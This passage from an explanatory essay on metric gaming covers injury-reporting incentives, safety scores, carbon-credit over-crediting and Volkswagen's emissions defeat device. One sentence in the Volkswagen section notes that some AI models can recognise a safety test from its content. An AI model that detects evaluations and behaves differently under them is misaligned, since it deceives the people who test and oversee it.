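Rewards were associated with more reporting. Where individual workers could win cash or prizes for avoiding injury, 56 per cent of apprentices said that colleagues usually reported injuries, compared with 45 per cent elsewhere. The difference was similar for group rewards, but there was none for rewards to supervisors. These results are some evidence against the idea that bonuses suppress reporting, but they don't show that prizes encourage it. Sites with rewards were also more likely to coach workers on safety, and firms that can afford prizes may run better reporting systems. The apprentices were also judging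 their colleagues' behaviour, and may not have known about injuries that colleagues hid well. One apprentice did say that bonuses discouraged reporting, describing the attitude on some crews as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days."

GAO estimated that 22 per cent of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates, and nearly three-quarters of those rewarded them for having no reported injuries. Earlier research on how rewards affect reporting was limited. GAO found six studies of safety incentives, but only two examined reporting, and neither found an effect. One of the two studied rewards for safe behaviour. The other studied rewards for low rates, but relied on nurses' impressions of how often people reported injuries. Several of the experts GAO interviewed still suspected an effect, especially where a whole team loses its reward if one member gets hurt. They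 said the effect is hard to measure because researchers rarely have access to the medical records that would identify workers who didn't report their injuries.

The evidence about managers is somewhat better, because Wuellner and Bonauto compared workplaces whose survey returns were missing compensation claims with workplaces whose returns were complete. A third of the 42 workplaces with missing claims used injury data to judge supervisors or the people who kept the injury records, compared with 13 per cent of the 68 workplaces with complete returns. Both groups complied about equally poorly with the recording rules in general, so ignorance of the rules does not easily explain the difference. But only about 14 workplaces in the first group and 9 in the second used injury data this way, and workplaces with missing claims also ran multiple shifts more often, which makes it easier to lose track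 of an injury.

These studies make a good case against punishing people for injuries. The case against paying them for low rates is weaker, because no study here measured reporting before and after a bonus began. The evidence has been slow to improve. *When Good Safety Numbers Hide Great Risks*, a February 2026 trade article in Occupational Health & Safety, still relies on Pransky, the Washington research and the carpenters' survey. It does offer a simple check, comparing a company's first-aid logs and clinic referrals with its recordable injuries, and warns that a company that makes reporting easier will often look worse at first.

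### The rise of light duty in the 1990s

The American injury statistics changed in a suspicious way during the 1990s. Miller and Waehrer, in *Understanding Occupational Injury and Illness Trends*, a report for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), give the figures per 100 full-time workers:

| | 1992 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| All injuries and illnesses | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Cases with days away from work | 3.0 | 1.9 |
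| Cases with restricted work only | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The rate of lost-time cases fell by 1.1, more than a third, while the rate of restricted-work cases rose by 0.4, or half. Employers might have been moving injured workers to light duty to protect their lost-time rates. But the rise is only about a third the size of the fall, so this probably cannot explain most of the fall unless restricted-work cases would otherwise have dropped sharply too. It cannot explain any of the fall in total cases, because the total includes restricted-work cases.

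The rise in light duty may have an innocent explanation in disability law. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 required employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers, such as special equipment or a different job. Most workplace injuries do not count as disabilities under the Act, but an employer who has bought the equipment and learned to rearrange jobs can offer light duty more cheaply to any worker. Enquiries to a national advice service on accommodations rose from 6,500 in 1990 to about 40,000 a year in the late 1990s.

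Miller and Waehrer tested this with records from individual workplaces for 1987 to 1999. As they expected, the accommodation rule was associated with more restricted-work cases. It was also associated with more cases with days away, at least in large firms, though these should have fallen if employers had simply been replacing days off with light duty. They suggest that confusion about the law, or fear of lawsuits, may have changed how large firms handled injuries, and that light duty may have shortened absences without preventing them.

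They also found that when states narrowed the injuries that qualified for compensation, employers reported fewer injuries of every kind. Workers who don't expect compensation have less reason to report an injury. Some of the decade's improvement therefore probably came from changes in reporting, which could have happened without anyone gaming the numbers.

### Do fewer injuries mean fewer deaths?

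Companies often defend injury rates as a safety metric by arguing that minor injuries warn of serious ones. Heinrich, an American writer on industrial accidents, concluded in the 1930s that many minor incidents precede each severe one. Later versions of his "safety triangle" add that minor and severe accidents occur in a fixed ratio and have similar causes. If so, a company that prevents cuts and sprains will also prevent deaths.

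Hallowell and colleagues tested this on monthly records that ten companies in construction, power, and oil and gas had kept for at least 15 years. Trends in TRIR had no discernible association with deaths. It also took at least 100 months of TRIR data to predict later rates with reasonable accuracy.

Research on American mines suggests otherwise. Yorio and Moore (2018) tested the triangle on more than 25,000 workplaces. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), which applied the triangle to individual mines, reports that less severe incidents can predict deaths in a following year, though with significant caveats. Cooper considers the evidence on each side strong and the question still open.

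Both findings could be true, because they come from different comparisons. Across thousands of mines, the dangers vary enormously. An underground mine with a bad roof will probably have more broken arms and more deaths than a well-run gravel pit, so injury counts help identify the dangerous mines. Within one large construction company, however, a change in TRIR from 0.9 to 1.1 may be mostly chance, and random changes in minor injuries don't help predict deaths.

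Ten companies may also have had too few deaths to reveal a modest link. A company that expects ten deaths in a decade would expect eight if it became a fifth safer, but chance alone typically moves a count of ten by about three. Hallowell and colleagues claim to have "debunked" the idea that reducing TRIR lowers the risk of severe accidents, but failing to find an association is not enough to support that claim.

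The mix of injuries matters too. A company that lowers its injury rate by handing out better gloves will have fewer cut fingers but just as many falls from scaffolding. If it instead persuades its clinics to close cuts with adhesive strips rather than stitches, so that fewer cuts have to be recorded, the rate will fall but workers will cut their fingers just as often. Neither line of research shows whether pushing the rate down will save lives, which is what a company most wants to know.

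The connection is probably weakest for disasters. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. According to GAO, the refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and an independent panel found in January 2007 that workers there feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. The precautions that prevent a refinery explosion, such as sound vessels and working instruments, are mostly different from those that prevent cuts and falls. They can deteriorate for a long time without hurting anyone, and so without changing the injury rate. A worker who noticed a faulty gauge could not improve her bonus by reporting it. A company could therefore have paid such bonuses in full up to the day before the explosion, though this does not show that the bonuses contributed to it.

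### Counting safeguards instead of injuries

Deaths are too rare to guide safety decisions, and death counts can become targets, as they did under China's ceilings on accident deaths. One response is to count the conditions that make a death likely. Cooper suggests a serious injury rate that also includes incidents that could have caused a serious injury. This would cover a beam that lands a metre from a worker, but someone has to judge whether each incident could have caused a serious injury, and that person may work for the company.

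Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, propose a more precise measure. An observer visits a crew at work and lists every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of physical energy, roughly the energy of a 75-kilogram worker falling two metres. Earlier research had found that above this level the most likely result of contact is a serious injury or death. (The observer can use a set of 13 icons, such as a suspended load or heavy vehicles near people on foot, to avoid most of the calculations.) She then checks whether each hazard has a *direct control*, which must meet three conditions:

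- It targets that particular hazard.
- When someone has installed, verified and used it properly, it removes the energy or brings the exposure below 1,500 joules.
- It still works if a worker makes an unintentional mistake.

The score is the share of high-energy hazards that have a direct control. A machine guard can count as a direct control, but training and warning signs cannot because they fail when someone is distracted.

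In their example, a crew uses a crane to lift a shelter over a pipe. The observer finds nine high-energy hazards. Five have direct controls, including a switched-off power line and a pipe on engineered supports. The other four are the suspended load, its swing, the moving machine that carries it and the site traffic. The only practical control for any of these four is a solid barrier, which the crew has not put up. The score is 5 ÷ 9, or 56 per cent.

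Unlike an injury rate, this measure can give a crew a low score on a day when nobody is hurt, and the observer knows what to fix before she leaves. It also produces far more data. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell estimate that a company making 100 safety observations a month could collect more than 1,000 assessments a year. With 1,000 independent assessments, a score of 56 per cent would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The actual margin would be wider, because hazards on the same site tend to share the same good or bad management.

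When Oguz Erkal and Hallowell proposed the measure, nobody had tested whether it predicts injuries or deaths. The measure also depends on what a visitor can see. An observer at a refinery might check that the gas cylinders are secure but have no way of knowing that a gauge inside a process unit reads too low.

Once a bonus depends on the score, an observer who wants to help the crew can raise it in several ways without anyone adding a barrier. She could decide that the swinging load has slightly less than 1,500 joules, which removes an uncontrolled hazard from the list and raises the score to 5 out of 8, or 63 per cent. She could list three more secure gas cylinders as separate hazards and reach 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent. Accepting a worker with a flag as a direct control for the traffic would give 6 out of 9, which is also 67 per cent. She could also visit when the crane is idle.

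Oguz Erkal and Hallowell warn that people will manipulate any metric that carries an incentive, and they recommend using theirs to learn and improve rather than to compare companies or teams. Clients may ignore that advice, because they use TRIR to choose contractors and would want its replacement for the same purpose. A client who uses the score that way should at least ask for the full list of hazards behind it and send a second observer, unannounced, to assess some of the same crews on the same day.

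## Setting the baseline: carbon credits

Unlike an injury rate, which counts events that happened even if some go unrecorded, a carbon credit counts emissions that did not happen, so part of it is always an estimate. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the air or removed from it. An airline that buys 1,000 credits from a forest project can claim to have cancelled out 1,000 tonnes of its own emissions. If the forest was never in danger, protecting it saved nothing and the airline's emissions have not been cancelled out. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, governments could also use credits to meet binding targets. The treaty's two credit schemes and the four largest independent certifiers have issued about 5.2 billion credits, according to *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, a research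 review by Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025).

### The calculation behind a credit

Credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

Baseline emissions are what would be expected without the project, and project emissions are what occurs with it. *Leakage* is the emissions that a project shifts elsewhere, as when loggers leave a protected forest and cut down the one next door. Two other conditions matter but are not in the formula. A project has *additionality* if it would not have gone ahead without the money from credits. *Permanence* means that the carbon stays out of the air. No forest owner can guarantee this, because any forest can catch fire.

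Suppose a developer predicts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares a year without protection. The project starts, the forest loses 300 hectares, and the certifier credits the developer with saving 700. (Each hectare converts into tonnes according to the carbon it stores.) Similar unprotected forests lose 350 hectares. On that evidence the project saved 50 hectares, and only about 7 per cent of its credits are real.

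The developer could earn credits for another 50 hectares by hiring guards and helping farmers use less land, or by predicting a loss of 1,050 hectares instead of 1,000. The second option costs almost nothing, so *k* in the earlier model is very large.

The 7 per cent figure is sensitive to how much the comparison forests lost. If they had lost 400 hectares, the real share would double to 14 per cent, and if they had lost 300, it would be zero. But they would have had to lose 1,000 to justify every credit, so an evaluator can be quite unsure how many credits are real and still be confident that most are not.

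Developers can also underestimate leakage and the risk of fire. Romm and colleagues cite a study of 86 forest projects in which 29 claimed no leakage and 28 deducted a median of 6 per cent for it. Published estimates of leakage through the timber market are typically above 70 per cent.

### Why nobody in the trade corrects a high baseline

Buyers of carbon credits have less reason than most buyers to check what they paid for. A company that buys a tonne of avoided emissions receives only a certificate, which serves its purpose whether or not the emissions were avoided. A high baseline also makes each credit cheaper, because it produces more of them. Romm and colleagues describe an analysis of the 20 companies that used the most credits between 2020 and 2023. It found that 87 per cent of their credits came from project types with a higher risk of over-crediting.

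A high baseline gives the developer more credits to sell. Certifiers compete for projects and collect a fee for each credit they issue, so a strict certifier loses business to a lenient one. Auditors check the paperwork, but the developer usually chooses and pays them. The people whom climate change will harm lose out, and they have no part in the sale.

One Kyoto scheme, Joint Implementation, did give host countries a reason to object to false credits. It covered projects in countries with binding emissions targets. For every credit issued, the host country had to give up one tonne of its own emissions allowance, so a false credit would have forced it to cut a tonne elsewhere. But several countries had received far more allowances than they needed and could give up the surplus without cutting emissions. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*,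 found that about 95 per cent of the credits came from countries with a large surplus. They judged that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably did not represent additional reductions. Requiring the host to give up allowances still seems a sensible safeguard, but it only works where allowances are scarce.

### How many credits are real?

The broadest estimate comes from Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects, and the results cover almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued. They also reviewed 51 studies of similar work that earned no credits, such as handing out efficient stoves, but used these only to help explain the results. For each credited project they calculated:

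Real share = additionality × emission reduction ÷ credits issued

Additionality is 0 if the project would have happened anyway and 1 if it depended entirely on credits. Averaged with more weight on projects that issued more credits, the real share came to less than 16 per cent. (Their rounded totals, with 812 million of 972 million credits not real, imply slightly more than 16.) It varied widely by type of project:

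| Project type | Real share | What researchers compared the projects with |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction | Wind farms built without credits |
| Improved forest management in the US | No significant reduction | Similar forests outside the scheme |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Households without the stove, or published data on stove and fuel use |
| Destroying SF₆, an industrial gas | 16% | The same plants when extra waste gas earned no extra credits, and standard values |
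| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Similar unprotected forests |
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% | The same plants when extra waste gas earned no extra credits |

These comparisons vary in strength. The strongest is a randomised trial of one stove project in India, in which 96 of 187 households received an efficient stove. Those households burned about as much firewood as the rest, and 40 per cent of them kept using their old stove too. Another 51 stove projects had no control group, so researchers recalculated the savings from published evidence about how often people use such stoves and what they burn. In China, wind farms with credits looked no less profitable than those without, which suggests that investors would have built them even without credits. The figure for HFC-23 comes from only a handful of plants.

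Probst and colleagues counted the effect of wind power and forest management as zero because the studies found no significant effect, but studies can miss small effects. Other choices probably made the credits look better than they were. The calculation leaves out permanence and double counting, where two parties claim the same reduction, and most of the stove estimates omit leakage and additionality. It also uses developers' figures for carbon per hectare of forest, which one study of 12 projects found to be 23 to 30 per cent above values in the scientific literature.

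The 16 per cent figure covers only projects that researchers have studied, and may not hold for the other four-fifths of credits. Several of the review's co-authors also wrote studies it includes, so the review is not a fully independent check on those studies. A low share of real reductions also does not show whether anyone inflated a baseline on purpose.

### The dispute over comparison forests

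Forest protection credits have been the most disputed, because checking them depends on finding forests that show what would have happened without the project. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) built a *synthetic control* for each project, a weighted combination of unprotected areas in the same country whose forest loss matched the project's in the years before it began. They estimated the project's effect from any later gap between the two. Eighteen projects had published enough data to check their credits. Their developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which the comparison supported 5.5 million, or 6.2 per cent.

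In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) replied that many of the comparison areas were poor matches. Three of the four comparison areas for one project in dense Congolese rainforest were in savanna. When Mitchard and colleagues left out one step in choosing the areas, the verdict on seven projects reversed. They also objected that West and colleagues had divided by the number of credits developers expected rather than the smaller number certifiers had issued. Correcting this and a second calculation error raised the share of real credits to 9.8 per cent.

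Their objection to the satellite data could matter more. Suppose satellites detect a share *d* of real clearings and wrongly report a share *f* of intact forest as cleared. The measured difference in clearing between two areas of equal size is then the true difference multiplied by (*d* − *f*). In wet tropical forest *d* is about 0.83 and *f* about 0.002, so a true saving of 50 hectares would be measured as 41. In the drier parts of Africa one study estimated *d* at 0.19 and *f* at 0.08, which would reduce the measured saving to 5.5 hectares. The correction is small for most rainforest projects, but it could overturn the results for some African ones.

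Mitchard and several co-authors worked for Space Intelligence, a satellite-mapping company, and another co-author sat on an advisory group at Verra, the largest certifier, which had approved these projects. These ties are a reason to check their arguments rather than dismiss them, and later researchers have partly done so. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Tom Swinfield and colleagues, 2025) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. In total, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, and the choice of forest map did not explain the gap. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls for 52 projects in 12 countries. According to Asianet Newsable's *Study reveals most forest based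 carbon credits lack real climate impact*, the researchers linked 35 million of 228 million credits, about 15 per cent, to real reductions.

Evaluators agree much less about individual projects. Probst and colleagues compared the work of West's group with a 2022 evaluation by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, which matched small squares of forest on a satellite map. Across all the projects each group studied, the results imply that 8 and 42 per cent of credits were real, respectively. For the 26 projects that both studied, the figures were much closer, at 10.5 and 18.5 per cent, but the correlation between the two groups' project scores was only 0.4. A buyer can therefore put more trust in the overall finding that forest projects were heavily over-credited than in any single project's score.

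A project can be heavily over-credited and still do useful conservation. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025) reports that Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found 47 per cent less deforestation in 40 projects than in matched areas, although the absolute reductions were small. If a project halved its yearly loss from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent of the forest, but its baseline was a loss of 2.3 per cent, it would receive more than ten times the credits it deserved. The University of Cambridge said in *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that four in five of the projects in Swinfield's study, published in a journal in April 2026, had protected forest, and that nine large ones accounted for much of the over-crediting. Tang and colleagues found significant reductions in only a minority of project areas. The two findings may differ partly because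 the tests were different, since a small project can save some forest without the reduction being statistically significant.

### Honest error, selection and gaming

A baseline can be far too high without anyone having cheated. In the Brazilian Amazon, deforestation fell sharply between 2004 and 2012 after the government acted against it. Developers who had based their projections on the earlier rates then received carbon credits for reductions the government had caused. Verra's older rules fixed baselines for ten years, so such errors persisted. But West and colleagues point out that the six countries in their later study had no comparable national fall in deforestation, so this explanation does not apply to them.

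When forest owners can choose whether to join, a baseline can produce false credits even if it is accurate on average. Suppose a certifier gives every owner in a region a baseline of 20 hectares of logging a year, which is the true average. Without credits, half the owners would log 10 hectares and half would log 30. Those who would log 10 can join, change nothing and collect credits for 10 hectares. Those who would log 30 must give up 10 hectares of timber before they earn anything, so many will stay out. If only the first group joins, every credit is false, even though nobody has lied.

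Something like this seems to have happened in American forest management. A study of 90 projects, described by Probst and colleagues, found that the owners who joined had already been logging less than the regional average for decades. After joining, some logged less and others logged more, and the changes roughly cancelled out. Wind power has a simpler version of the same problem. Wind farms earn far more from selling electricity than from selling credits, so credits rarely determine whether a project goes ahead.

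Gaming is harder to establish, because the records show which baseline a developer chose but not why. Swinfield and colleagues trace the over-crediting to the comparison areas and models that projects chose, and the University of Cambridge says the comparison areas were often more exposed to deforestation than the projects were. The same pattern would result whether a developer tried several permitted methods and kept the most profitable or sincerely believed that the forest was in danger. The rules left room for a tactic like that of Campbell's cynical administrator, who starts a programme in the worst year and the worst place.

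It is easier to recognise gaming when the rules change and behaviour changes with them.

### The plants that made more waste gas

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. The waste usually amounts to 1.5 to 4 per cent of the refrigerant, depending partly on how the operator runs the plant. HFC-23 warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide, as does SF₆, which manufacturers use in electrical equipment. Burning HFC-23 instead of releasing it benefits the climate, but a plant has no financial reason to do so without credits or regulation. There is therefore seldom any doubt about additionality, which means that the reduction would not have happened without the credits.

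Destroying these gases earned far more than it cost. The treaty counted a tonne of SF₆ as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at 10 euros a credit, destroying one tonne of the gas earned 239,000 euros. Destroying HFC-23 cost less than one euro per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The amount of waste gas a plant generated also set its baseline. If an operator let the waste rate rise from 2 to 3 per cent and burned all the waste gas, the plant would earn 50 per cent more credits while making the same amount of refrigerant.

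Kollmuss and colleagues examined the registered projects in Russia, which covered HFC-23 and SF₆ production at two sites. Two of the three projects had started under rules that removed the reward for extra waste. In June 2011 those two projects dropped these safeguards and applied the change retroactively from January 2010. Starting in the second quarter of 2011, generation of both waste gases jumped to unprecedented levels at both sites. Most of the increase came from a higher waste rate, not higher production. The third project never had safeguards, and its waste also rose once it could claim credits. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that 28 to 33 million of the credits issued without safeguards, or 66 to 79 per cent, were excess.

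Chance is unlikely to explain why four production lines changed just when extra waste became profitable. Poor forecasting is also an unlikely explanation, because the operators controlled the quantity they were forecasting. Part of the reported rise may not have been real. In some periods the two older projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated, and the auditor did not object. Russia's national emissions inventory would have been a useful held-out measure, because the plants earned nothing from it. The inventory listed SF₆ emissions of 28 to 53 tonnes a year before the projects began, yet the projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes a year.

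The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* reports that Kollmuss said researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts, and that a Russian carbon-market specialist rejected the accusation. Whether or not there was fraud, the metric improved because the plants produced, or reported, more of the pollutant. Burning the additional gas did not undo the harm, because each excess credit allowed a buyer to emit another tonne of carbon dioxide.

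The evidence from developing countries is more mixed. Under the other Kyoto scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, 19 HFC-23 projects there earned over 540 million credits. Two of the plants produced less waste gas when they could not claim credits for it. However, Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* describes an analysis in which some plants received too many credits and others too few, so the errors may have cancelled out overall. The scheme's board later tightened the rules, but most plants never used the new rules because demand for their credits had disappeared.

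HFC-23 projects still have the highest share of real credits in Probst's table. Plants inflated the baseline, but they also destroyed a lot of gas that would otherwise have escaped. Wind developers didn't need to change their behaviour, and almost none of their credits appear to be real. Evidence of gaming is therefore a poor guide to what share of credits is false.

### Can better rules fix the baseline?

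Romm and colleagues conclude that many of the problems are intractable. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions but cannot observe why the owner decided to cut them. They cite a study of Chinese manufacturers under the Clean Development Mechanism, which found that projects that needed no help could be approved even when the technical monitoring was nearly perfect. Romm and colleagues would end the use of credits from forest protection, renewable energy and soil carbon to offset emissions. Companies could still pay for such projects, but the payments would count as contributions and would not be subtracted from the companies' own emissions.

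They make exceptions for landfill gas capture and some cookstove projects. Cookstoves did badly in Probst's review, but the risk of over-crediting was lowest under a method that meters stove or fuel use. Most other methods rely partly on surveys, and people may tell the developer what it wants to hear. A meter replaces much of the estimate with a measurement, although the baseline still requires an assumption about what the household would otherwise have burned.

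Certifiers and many forest researchers think better baselines can rescue more than this. One approach updates the baseline as events unfold. Under a newer Verra method for managed forests, developers compare project plots with similar plots from a national forest inventory and keep monitoring both, as Green Earth's *Verra sets a new standard for forest carbon credits* explains. A fall in timber prices then affects both sets of plots, so it earns nobody a credit. Verra (2025) announced in December that 18,326 credits from family-owned forests in the Appalachians were the first from this method to carry an independent quality label.

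Updated baselines also have weaknesses. West and colleagues warn that good comparison forests may not exist, or that somebody could damage them on purpose. Leakage can also distort the comparison. Suppose that, without the project, its forest and the comparison forest would each have lost 350 hectares. The project pushes 50 hectares of logging into the comparison forest, so its own forest loses 300 hectares and the comparison forest loses 400. The project earns credits for 100 hectares although it has saved no forest.

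Another approach is to have someone other than the developer set the baseline. Verra introduced such a method for tropical forests in November 2023, and *VM0048 after two years* (2026), by Calyx Global, which sells ratings of carbon credits, describes how it works. An independent data provider maps the risk of deforestation across a whole country or state and divides the expected loss among all the forests in it. Developers can no longer choose a convenient reference area, and the shares cannot add up to more than the total. The baseline lasts six years instead of ten. But developers still choose the figure for carbon per hectare and monitor their own deforestation, and a baseline based on a ten-year average will still be too high where deforestation is falling.

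When Calyx Global applied the new maps to 15 established Brazilian projects, it estimated that they would receive about 40 per cent fewer credits on average, and some over 90 per cent fewer. The average cut may still be too small, because projects that had over-claimed by a factor of 10.7 would need to lose about 91 per cent of their credits. But the 40 and 91 per cent figures cover different projects, and a few very large projects dominate the second, so comparing them does not show whether the new baselines are still too high.

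Some developers also avoided the new maps for a while. Projects that applied for verification within six months of a map's release could use their old baselines for one more round. Two of the five Peruvian projects seeking verification in April 2026 were going to use their old baselines, as were probably all four in three Brazilian states. Calyx Global notes that some could not afford to wait for the maps, so not every early application should be called gaming. A regulator who replaces a lenient metric should still expect a rush to use the old one, and can prevent it by choosing a cut-off date that falls before the announcement.

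Baselines for whole regions can also be too high. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, a private body that awards the quality label, withheld it from 58.4 million credits issued under a programme for heavily forested regions with little deforestation. According to Ethical Marketing News' *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions*, the council wants evidence that future emissions would have been much higher than past ones. Some of its advisers wanted it to be stricter. Romm and colleagues report that two members of its expert panel resigned in November 2024 over its approval of other forest methods. Labelled credits made up 18 per cent of supply in early 2026, according to Green Earth's *Compliance and quality redefine carbon credit supply in Q1 2026* (2026), but a label certifies the method and does not measure what a project achieved.

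The evidence for the new rules therefore consists mostly of forecasts. As of April 2026, certifiers had not issued any credits under Verra's new tropical method, so nobody could compare such credits with what later happened in similar forests. Swinfield and colleagues argue that independent assessors and stricter methods are necessary but not enough, and that certifiers should issue credits only after making that comparison. Accurate counting would make credits much more expensive. The project that saved 50 hectares and sold credits for 700 would have to charge 14 times as much per credit to raise the same money. That is about $80 a credit, based on the average price of $5.69 in early 2026.

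## Setting the test conditions: Volkswagen and diesel emissions

Regulators can collect a car's exhaust, weigh the pollutants and compare the result with a legal limit, without having to guess what would have happened otherwise. Volkswagen still sold nearly 11 million diesel cars that passed the official test but polluted far more on the road. It could do this because it knew in advance exactly what the test would involve.

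The pollutants were nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that form when fuel burns at high temperature and that can cause or worsen lung disease. Modern diesel cars use one or more of three systems to control them:

- *Exhaust gas recirculation* (EGR) feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, which cools the burning fuel so that less NOx forms.
- A *lean NOx trap* stores NOx on a catalyst, and the engine burns extra fuel from time to time to clear it.
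- *Selective catalytic reduction* (SCR) sprays a urea solution into the exhaust, which turns NOx into nitrogen and water.

Carmakers say that EGR clogs engines, traps use fuel, and SCR uses a fluid that needs refilling. They therefore have reasons to run these systems no harder than they must.

### A test that a car can recognise

In the laboratory, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, second by second. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, publishes the American schedule for city driving in *Appendix I to Part 86*. Fixing the schedule makes the test repeatable, so a regulator can compare two cars fairly and a manufacturer can check a design before building it.

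A fixed schedule also makes the test easy to recognise. The wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves, and the car speeds up and slows down at exactly the published moments. Almost no real journey follows this pattern. The car's computer already receives most of the relevant data, so recognising the test takes only some extra software, which costs almost nothing to copy into each car. In the earlier model, *k* is very large here. Some AI models can likewise recognise a safety test from its content.

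### What Volkswagen's software did

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the method in a notice of violation sent to Volkswagen on 18 September 2015. Software in the engine's computer tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these readings matched the official test, the engine used settings that Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", after the dynamometer, the set of laboratory rollers. At all other times it used a "road calibration", which made the SCR system or the NOx trap less effective. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the resulting emissions at up to 40 times the standard.

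A *defeat device* is software or hardware that weakens a car's emission controls outside the official test. Volkswagen's device shows that the cars' equipment could meet the limit, at least for the length of a test.

### Three cars in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) is a research group that advises governments on vehicle pollution. European governments had growing evidence that diesel cars polluted heavily on the road, and the ICCT wanted to find out whether diesels sold in the United States were clean in real use. It hired West Virginia University to test three of them in 2013. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

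Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted the cars with portable instruments that analysed the exhaust during the drive (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They drove each car on motorways, in cities and in the hills. The California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, also tested two of the cars on rollers in its laboratory.

| Car | NOx control | On the road | In the laboratory |
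|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | SCR | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | SCR | Within the limit, except about 10 times in the hills | Not tested |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens. On the road, car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre as it had in the laboratory.

The team could rule out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. Diesels usually emit more just after a cold start, but these engines were already warm. Car C showed that hills made a difference, but car B averaged six times the limit on a mostly motorway trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, though it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed. Thompson and colleagues did not identify the cause, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars.

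The road test worked as a held-out measure, since no approval depended on it and Volkswagen's software did not recognise it. But nobody had to explain the result. According to the EPA's notice, Volkswagen blamed various technical problems and began a recall in December 2014. The California regulator then retested the cars and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device only when it became clear that the regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Courts later sent some former Volkswagen managers to prison.

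### The rest of the industry

Other companies' diesels also polluted more on the road than in official tests. In October 2014, eleven months before the EPA's notice, the ICCT (2014) published road measurements of 15 new diesel cars, covering 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the European limit.

After the scandal broke, European governments tested many more diesel cars. Meyer, Bernard and colleagues collected the results for the ICCT in *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars* (2023). They included cars built to the Euro 5 and Euro 6 standards, which the EU introduced in 2009 and 2014, but only models from before Europe added a road test. They called a result "suspicious" if it was high enough to suggest an illegal defeat device, and "extreme" if it made one almost certain. For most tests, extreme meant more than three or four times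 the limit.

Governments had run 1,400 of the tests under controlled conditions. Of these, 85 per cent of the Euro 5 results and 77 per cent of the Euro 6 results were suspicious, and about 42 per cent of all the results were extreme. In some sets of measurements by independent groups and roadside sensors, the suspicious share reached 100 per cent. Those figures count averages for a car model or engine family, so they are not directly comparable with shares of single tests.

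There is therefore very strong evidence that emissions were too high across the industry, but weaker evidence that nearly every carmaker cheated. The ICCT chose its own thresholds, some stricter than those of the European Commission's research centre, and a high reading does not show what caused it.

### Cheating, disputed exceptions and tuning

A car that passes in the laboratory and fails on the road may be doing any of three things.

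| What the car does | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test and changes its settings | Volkswagen's software | Illegal in the US, the EU and Britain |
| Weakens its controls outside certain conditions | EGR that shuts down in cold weather | Usually illegal in the EU, often lawful in Britain under a 2026 ruling |
| Has controls that suit the speeds and loads of the test | An SCR system too small for hard driving | Generally legal before road tests |

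Temperature was the most common source of dispute. Some cars ran EGR fully only when the air was between 15°C and 33°C, a range known as a *thermal window*, and reduced or stopped it outside that range. Europe's laboratory test took place at 20 to 30°C, so a car with this window always had its controls on during the test, without having to detect it. Carmakers said they were protecting the engine, and EU law allows some exceptions for that purpose. Meyer and colleagues found that manufacturers had told regulators about such low-temperature strategies in nearly 50 models.

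A manufacturer can tune a car to the test without using a switch, by fitting emission controls that cope with the gentle acceleration in the official schedule but not with the harder acceleration needed on a motorway slip road. Before road tests were introduced, this broke no emission limit, because the limit applied only to the laboratory test.

Manufacturers have responded to crash tests in the same way. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began to crash cars into a barrier that struck only the front corner on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating. Some manufacturers had visibly reinforced only the driver's side. The test had made drivers safer,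 but passengers had gained less. The institute then began to rate the passenger's side too.

### What the courts have decided

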